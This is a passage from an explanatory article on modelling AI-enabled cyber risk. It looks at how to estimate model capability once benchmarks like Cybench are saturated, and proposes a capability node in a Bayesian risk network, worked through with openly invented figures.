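The relationship in the fourth step is

log odds that the judge prefers model 1 = k × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where k measures how sensitive the judge is. Suppose k is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference with a capability of 1.0 in 30 of 40 comparisons. The log odds, with a small adjustment that prevents infinite values, are ln(31/11), or about 1.04. The new model is then 1.04/0.8 = 1.3 units above the reference, at 2.3. The full method averages such estimates over all references and benchmarks and pulls the result slightly towards the references' mean.

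The 16 new models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, all had published weights, because developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning. The tasks covered science, mathematics, coding and hacking. The hacking tasks came from Cybench and the easier InterCode. As a baseline, the researchers assigned every new model the average capability of the reference models, since all the models have the same score on saturated tasks. The mean squared error was 1.37 for this baseline and 0.26 for the judge's comparisons, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.2 and 0.5 units.

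The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores that newer models tend to be better. In hacking, the average capability of the study's models rose by about 0.7 units from early to late 2025 and by about 0.9 in the next half-year. A forecast that added the previous rise would probably have done much better than the baseline without reading any transcripts. In a more cautious analysis in the study, the judge's estimated error was 42% of the baseline's across the four fields, with an interval from 20% to 93%.

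The judge's advantage over the baseline shrinks further when the analysis includes only tasks that every reference model and every new model solved. The researchers ran this second analysis because some of the weaker models had failed tasks that counted as saturated in the main one. The table gives the judge's error as a share of the baseline's, so 1 means no improvement.

| Field | Three strongest references solve the task | All models solve the task |
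|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| All four | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The right-hand column is closer to the case of two models with perfect Cybench scores. In that column, the method still helps in hacking and coding, where solutions are long and models can solve problems in different ways. It no longer helps in science, where solutions are often short.

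The method gives a point estimate with a margin of error, but that margin applies only to new models that resemble the reference models. The study first included reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, among the new models of early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which would have led a risk analyst to badly underestimate the risk. The judges can also prefer a solution for the wrong reason. In one physics problem, the judge favoured the longer solution because it included a derivation, but missed a mistake in it.

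Hidden reasoning can also make the method less accurate. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the hacking transcripts, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models they tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they tested these models only on coding.

### Tests on real systems

*FrontierCyber*, from the AI security company Irregular, gives models real phones, databases and web services with their normal defences, and a fixed goal such as reading a phone's contacts. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. A hidden string shows whether the model reached the goal, as on Cybench, but models also get credit for partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model that should have access only to the phone's browser mentions that name, it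 has probably found a way past the browser's protections, even if it never reaches the contacts.

Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how often specialists have already searched it. It corrects the prediction after seeing what models achieve. Irregular acknowledges that this method loses the upper and lower limits on a model's ability that planted flaws provide. A success still sets an uncertain lower limit, but a failure is much less informative because the system may contain no flaw that leads to the goal.

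The difficulty also changes as companies repair flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time. This helps a developer who wants to know which of two current models is stronger, but it is less useful for a risk model, because an analyst who looks up an expert's estimate for a given score needs that score to mean the same thing a year later.

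### Which skill the extra signal measures

The transcript study offers some evidence that its estimates largely reflect general ability. Hacking and coding transcripts predicted capability in mathematics and science about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did. An analyst could still use the estimate, but only to the extent that general ability makes a model more useful to criminals. It would miss a difference between two models of equal general ability if one had special training in hacking.

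METR's scale has the same limitation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes. Both would help an attacker. But Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks differ from real work because a program scores them, no other people or AI agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks that models could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. METR's November tasks partly answer such criticism. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

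Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence that Mythos Preview is far ahead concerns exploitation. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model the flaw to exploit. Skill at exploiting known flaws matters for attacks on companies that haven't yet installed a published fix. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at real discoveries. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money.

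The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools when Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The result could also be a ceiling effect, since even a much better model can't find many flaws in code that has few left.

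AISI's network attacks are closer to what a ransomware group does, which partly addresses the concern of the experts in the 2025 pilot who thought isolated puzzles were too unlike real attacks. But the model starts with access to a network that nobody defends, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Completing 6 of 10 runs is therefore weak evidence of how likely the model is to succeed against a company that monitors its network. AISI is building ranges with active defences, partly because it expects undefended ones to stop separating the strongest models.

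## Rewriting the expert questions and the risk model

An analyst with results from harder tests still needs a way to include them in the risk estimate. The published risk models don't provide one, because they link a benchmark task directly to a risk factor. One remedy is to ask experts two questions instead of one and give capability its own variable in the model. Nobody seems to have published an elicitation that does this, so the design below is a proposal with invented numbers.

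### Two questions instead of one

Murray and colleagues encourage their experts to work out what else a model could probably do if it solves the named task. Each expert therefore judges both how capable the model is in general and what criminals could do with it, but gives a number only for the second judgement. The prompt for simulated experts comes closer to separating the two. In its first stage, the language model analyses the task and names, among other things, "the SIMPLEST problems that would likely be out of reach". But this analysis is written in prose, without probabilities, and the second stage turns it into a single estimate of harm.

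The table sets the original wording beside two questions that could replace it.

| Question | Wording | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "If X task is the hardest coding task that a theoretical LLM can solve", how likely is a crime group with full access to succeed in developing the malware? | Security specialists who also know AI |
| New, on capability | This model solved all 40 Cybench tasks, each on its first attempt, and a check found no leaked answers. Its other test results are attached. Divide 100 points among Levels 1 to 4 according to how likely each one is. | People who test AI models, and forecasters |
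| New, on harm | A crime group has unrestricted use of a model at Level 3. How likely is it to succeed in developing the malware? Give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. Do not allow for the model being stronger or weaker than described. | Security specialists |

The specialists answer the harm question once for every level and every risk factor. The last sentence of the question matters most because it keeps their guesses about the model's capability out of their estimates of harm.

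Security specialists need to be able to picture each level, so the descriptions refer to real tests. Two of these tests are AISI's simulated attacks The Last Ones, which targets a company network, and Cooling Tower, which targets an industrial control system.

| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Solves every Cybench task but finishes The Last Ones in only one run out of 20 |
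| 2 | Finishes The Last Ones in half its runs |
| 3 | Finishes The Last Ones in nine runs out of ten and Cooling Tower in half |
| 4 | Finishes both almost every time, and takes over a similar network with active defenders in half its runs |

The descriptions give success rates, so the experts don't have to imagine a model that solves one task reliably and fails at everything harder. The full versions would also state how many attempts and tokens the model gets, since the experts in the 2025 pilot made different assumptions about attempts. If nobody has checked for leaked answers, the list needs another level for models weaker than their scores suggest.

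Splitting the question also makes it easier to find people to answer it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that very few people have both deep knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity and enough knowledge of AI. The new questions don't require both. A ransomware specialist can say what a gang would do with a Level 3 model, while AI testers work out which models are at that level.

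Participants also discussed using generalist forecasters with good track records, but doubted whether they could judge how much an AI model helps with a particular step of an attack. Forecasters are better suited to the capability question, because a harder test may answer it within months. Organisers can then score the forecasts and learn whose to trust, whereas answers about harm may go unchecked for years. Experts simulated by a language model are a poor choice for this question, because the model would be judging systems like itself, a problem Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity".

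The new design needn't take more of the experts' time. Each expert made 50 estimates per round for the ransomware scenario. With the new design, they would make 40, one for each of the scenario's ten factors at each of four levels. Covering weaker models as well requires adding levels below the ceiling, which soon brings the total above 50.

### A capability node in the network

Murray and colleagues represent each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which. At the top are two nodes for the benchmark scores, one for Cybench and one for BountyBench. Arrows lead from them to the risk factors, and the factors combine into the yearly damage:

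score → risk factors → damage

The revised network has one more node:

score → capability → risk factors → damage

For each score, the capability node holds a probability for every level. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, nearly all the probability is on levels below Level 1. If it solves everything, the node holds the answer to the capability question, such as 30% for Level 1, 40% for Level 2, 20% for Level 3 and 10% for Level 4. The risk factors now depend on the level instead of the score. Capability causes the score, so a statistician might draw the first arrow from capability to score, but Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities.

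The change uses tools that Murray and colleagues already describe. Their methodology paper suggests adding a shared parent node when several events have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. It also proposes an abstract measure of capability as future work, for a different reason. Each risk factor currently depends on one benchmark, although two or more may be relevant. If experts estimated every combination of five Cybench tasks and five BountyBench tasks, they would make 25 estimates per factor, or 250 for ten factors. With a capability node, both scores help determine the capability level, and experts still make one estimate per factor and level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for several kinds of evaluation to inform a Bayesian network, including red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful behaviour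 out of a model).

The extra capability node also accounts for part of the dependence between factors. The workshop paper notes that ten factors form 45 possibly correlated pairs, and that most current risk models assume independence, which it calls "rarely justified". For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A handful of experts can't estimate 45 correlations. With the capability node, they don't have to estimate the part of each correlation that comes from the AI model, because a higher capability level raises all the factors at once. The node doesn't capture other links, such as profitable attacks drawing in more criminals.

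### One run of the simulation

Suppose the security specialists' average estimates are as follows. The Level 1 row repeats the earlier figures for a model exactly at the benchmark's ceiling.

| Level | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 8% | $200,000 | $5.8 million |
| 2 | 70 | 8 | 12% | $200,000 | $13.4 million |
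| 3 | 80 | 10 | 20% | $250,000 | $40 million |
| 4 | 100 | 15 | 30% | $300,000 | $135 million |

With the new node, one run of the simulation (statisticians call it a Monte Carlo simulation) goes like this:

1. The analyst sets the score node to a perfect score.
2. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the level. With probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a number up to 0.30 means Level 1, up to 0.70 Level 2, up to 0.90 Level 3, and anything higher Level 4. It draws 0.83, so this run is about a Level 3 model.
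3. It picks one of the security specialists at random.
4. It draws a value for every factor from that specialist's ranges for Level 3, and gets 74 groups, 11 attempts each, a 17% chance of success and $270,000 per success.
5. It multiplies them, which gives about $37.4 million.

In the next run the computer might draw 0.12, which means Level 1, and then 58 groups, 6 attempts, 9% and $190,000. The damage would be about $6 million. All four factors are lower than in the first run because they belong to a weaker AI model.

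Murray and colleagues already use only one expert's ranges in each run. If that expert pictured a very strong model throughout, the estimates stay consistent. But the computer draws each factor separately from its range. An expert who isn't sure how far beyond the benchmark a model might be will probably widen every range to allow for it. A single run can then combine the number of attackers a very strong model would attract with the chance of success a much weaker model would give them.

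With the invented figures, if the computer drew a separate level for each of the four factors, the average damage would fall from $29 million to $19 million, and the standard deviation from about $37 million to $12 million. The worst case, $135 million, has a probability of one in ten if the factors share a level, but one in 10,000 with separate draws, because it requires Level 4 on all four. A regulator who relied on separate draws would therefore underestimate the probability of the worst case by a factor of 1,000.

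In the nine-scenario study, all four factors contributed similar amounts of the uncertainty about total damage. This may be partly because the researchers fixed the score before each simulation. If capability could vary, it might well outweigh the rest, as it does in the invented example. Murray and colleagues think that another shared cause, the chance that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, would dominate every other parameter if they added a node for it.

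### How small errors compound

Suppose the experts picture a model exactly at the benchmark's ceiling, the real model is somewhat stronger, and each of their estimates is therefore 10% too low. For a single factor, hardly anyone would worry about an error of that size. But the ransomware scenario has ten factors, and if all ten are multiplied, the result is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of the true total. The estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.9. If each factor were 20% too low, the estimate would be about a ninth of the true total.

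Unrelated errors would distort the result much less. If five factors were 10% too low and the other five 10% too high, their product would be 0.9⁵ × 1.1⁵, or 95% of its true value. Errors from underrating the AI model don't cancel like this because they are all in the same direction.

The figure of 2.9 is close to the worst case for errors of 10%, because some factors are too close to their maximum to be 10% too low. An expert who puts a step's chance of success at 95% can't be more than 5% too low. If four of the ten factors are at their maximum and the other six are each 10% too low, the total is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its true value.

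A capability node removes only the errors that come from specialists picturing the wrong level. It doesn't make their estimates for each level more accurate. If they underrate every factor at Level 3 by 10%, the total for Level 3 will be just as low with the node as without it.

### Three tails and one more test

Nobody knows how capability is distributed among models with perfect scores, so the analyst should run the simulation with several tail distributions. The table shows results for three, with the factors fixed at the specialists' averages. Including the specialists' uncertainty about the factors would widen the spread of results.

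| Tail | Probability of Levels 1–4 | Average yearly damage | Chance of more than $30 million | Average after one more test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | 70/25/5/0 | $9 million | 5% | $13.7 million |
| Middle | 30/40/20/10 | $29 million | 30% | $14.1 million |
| Far above it | 10/20/40/30 | $60 million | 70% | $16.0 million |

For the last column, suppose that testers run the model on The Last Ones ten times and it finishes in six of the runs. A Level 2 model has about a 21% chance of this exact result and a Level 3 model about 1%, while the chance for the other two levels is close to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each level's probability by its chance of producing this result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. In the middle case, this gives Level 2 a probability of 97% and Level 3 a probability of 3%. The averages, which ranged from $9 million to $60 million,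 now lie between $13.7 million and $16 million. The new range is this narrow partly because there are only four levels, and the test would leave more doubt if there were more levels between 2 and 3.

Whether to report a range depends on the decision. Suppose a developer may release a model only if the expected damage is below $20 million. Before the extra test, the expected damage is below this limit with the first tail but above it with the other two. The analyst should then report the range from $9 million to $60 million and the assumption behind each end, because choosing a single figure would settle the decision with an assumption that nobody can check. After the test, all three tails give a result below the limit, so "about $15 million" is a fair summary.

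Sometimes experts can't justify any estimate of the tail, or the harm at the highest level could be almost any size. The analyst can then report only a minimum, here the $5.8 million for Level 1, and say that the test results set no upper limit.

Averaging the three tails into one would be a mistake because it would hide how much they differ. The workshop paper recommends using several risk models side by side and mentions that weather forecasters combine theirs with weights based on past accuracy. Analysts have no such record for the tails, so their weights would be another guess. The paper also observes that risk models may give very different estimates of total damage and still show the same countermeasure to be the most effective. A company that only wants to rank its defences may therefore not need to choose a tail.

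### Asking for the total directly

When SaferAI's researchers presented their work online, a critic argued that they were asking experts the wrong questions. The critic proposed showing experts the model itself, along with everything known about its capabilities, and asking them to estimate the yearly damage directly. The critic also doubted that much could be learned from benchmark scores about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation, and said they were working on adding evidence from sources such as simulated networks, transcripts and incident records.

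The critic mainly argued that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out effects that could change the total enormously. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more criminals will try it. If companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defence, and criminals will run out of the easiest victims. Governments may also step in. An expert can account for all of this when estimating the total, but not when estimating the chance of one step. Adding a capability node doesn't capture these effects, because they depend on how people respond and not on how strong the AI model is.

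The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on them more readily. The critic didn't accept this agreement as an advantage, because experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the organisers' model hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that experts who give different totals may be picturing different scenarios. They also want to know which factors drive the damage, which a single total can't show, so that defenders can decide where to spend their money.

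For an existing model with a perfect score, the direct question has a clear advantage over the original narrow one because experts can consider the model's results on harder tests. They could give different totals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while the published risk model gives both the same estimate if they solve the same tasks.

The advantage disappears when the question is about a model that doesn't exist yet. An expert asked for the total damage from "a model that saturates Cybench" again has to guess how strong that model will be. A direct total is also hard to update. When the invented model finished six of ten runs on The Last Ones, the analyst could change the probabilities of the levels and rerun the simulation, but with a direct total the experts would have to answer again.

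The two methods can check each other, and SaferAI's researchers say they would like to use both but haven't had the time or money. Suppose the network gives $29 million and experts who estimate the total directly say $100 million. If the network has ten factors, an average shortfall of 12% per factor could explain the gap. The experts could also expect something the network leaves out, such as a rush of new attackers. The organisers can ask them which it is. Because the levels are separate, the organisers can also ask for a direct total at Level 3 alone, which removes disagreement about capability from the comparison.

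### Evidence on breaking questions down

The researchers supported the use of narrow questions by pointing to the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites three studies published between 1988 and 1996 as evidence that breaking a question into parts leads to better estimates. They added that these studies are old and may not apply to AI risk.

Murray and colleagues think that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, but that experts may imagine a different mechanism for each question. The combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could happen. They therefore leave a step whole if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it.

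But leaving a step whole can make the question harder. An attacker may have to gain higher access rights several times during one attack, and the experts in the nine-scenario study had to give one estimate covering all of those times. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the estimates worse and suggest breaking such steps down further in future work.

None of this evidence is directly about splitting the expert question into one about capability and one about harm. Researchers could test the capability question by showing a panel only the saturated results of existing models, asking it to place those models on the list of levels, and comparing its answers with the models' scores on harder tests. Testing the harm question would require trials in which people attempt attack steps with and without an AI model. Murray and colleagues already hope to publish predictions before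 such trials begin. If one panel answered the original question and another answered the two new ones, the trials would show which panel's predictions were closer to the results.

### Models that nobody has seen

One objection to the new design is that experts can't judge what criminals would do with a Level 4 model when no such model exists. The ransomware study gives some support to this objection. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they trust their colleagues. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. Experts who make such mistakes about tasks described to them won't become reliable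 when asked about hypothetical models.

But the original design has this problem too. When Murray and colleagues asked about saturation in 2025, no model had reached it, so experts had to imagine such a model from descriptions of benchmark tasks. The new levels add success rates in simulated attacks, and testers have already seen models near Level 2. The organisers can also let experts decline to answer for Level 4. If experts decline, the analyst uses the Level 3 estimate as a minimum for Level 4 and sets no maximum. This makes the result less precise, but it shows the limits of the experts' knowledge.

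The other objection is that the split adds false precision. Jackson and colleagues warn that new parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them, and their workshop participants worried that finer detail may give "a false sense of accuracy" when data are scarce. The capability node does add three free parameters for a perfect score, since the four probabilities must add up to 100%.

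Leaving these numbers out doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. A risk model without a capability node uses the estimates for the last task on its list for every AI model with a perfect score. This amounts to assigning a probability of 100% to one capability level, which is more precise and less plausible than any of the three tails in the table.

The objection is right when harm hardly increases with capability above the ceiling. In the earlier example of an attack limited by the victim's monitoring, the chance of success was 40% for a model at the ceiling and could never exceed 42%. All tails would give nearly the same estimate, so the extra node would only take up the experts' time. An analyst can check for this with little effort by first asking a few specialists about Levels 1 and 4 only. If their estimates for the two levels are close for every factor, the original network is good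 enough.
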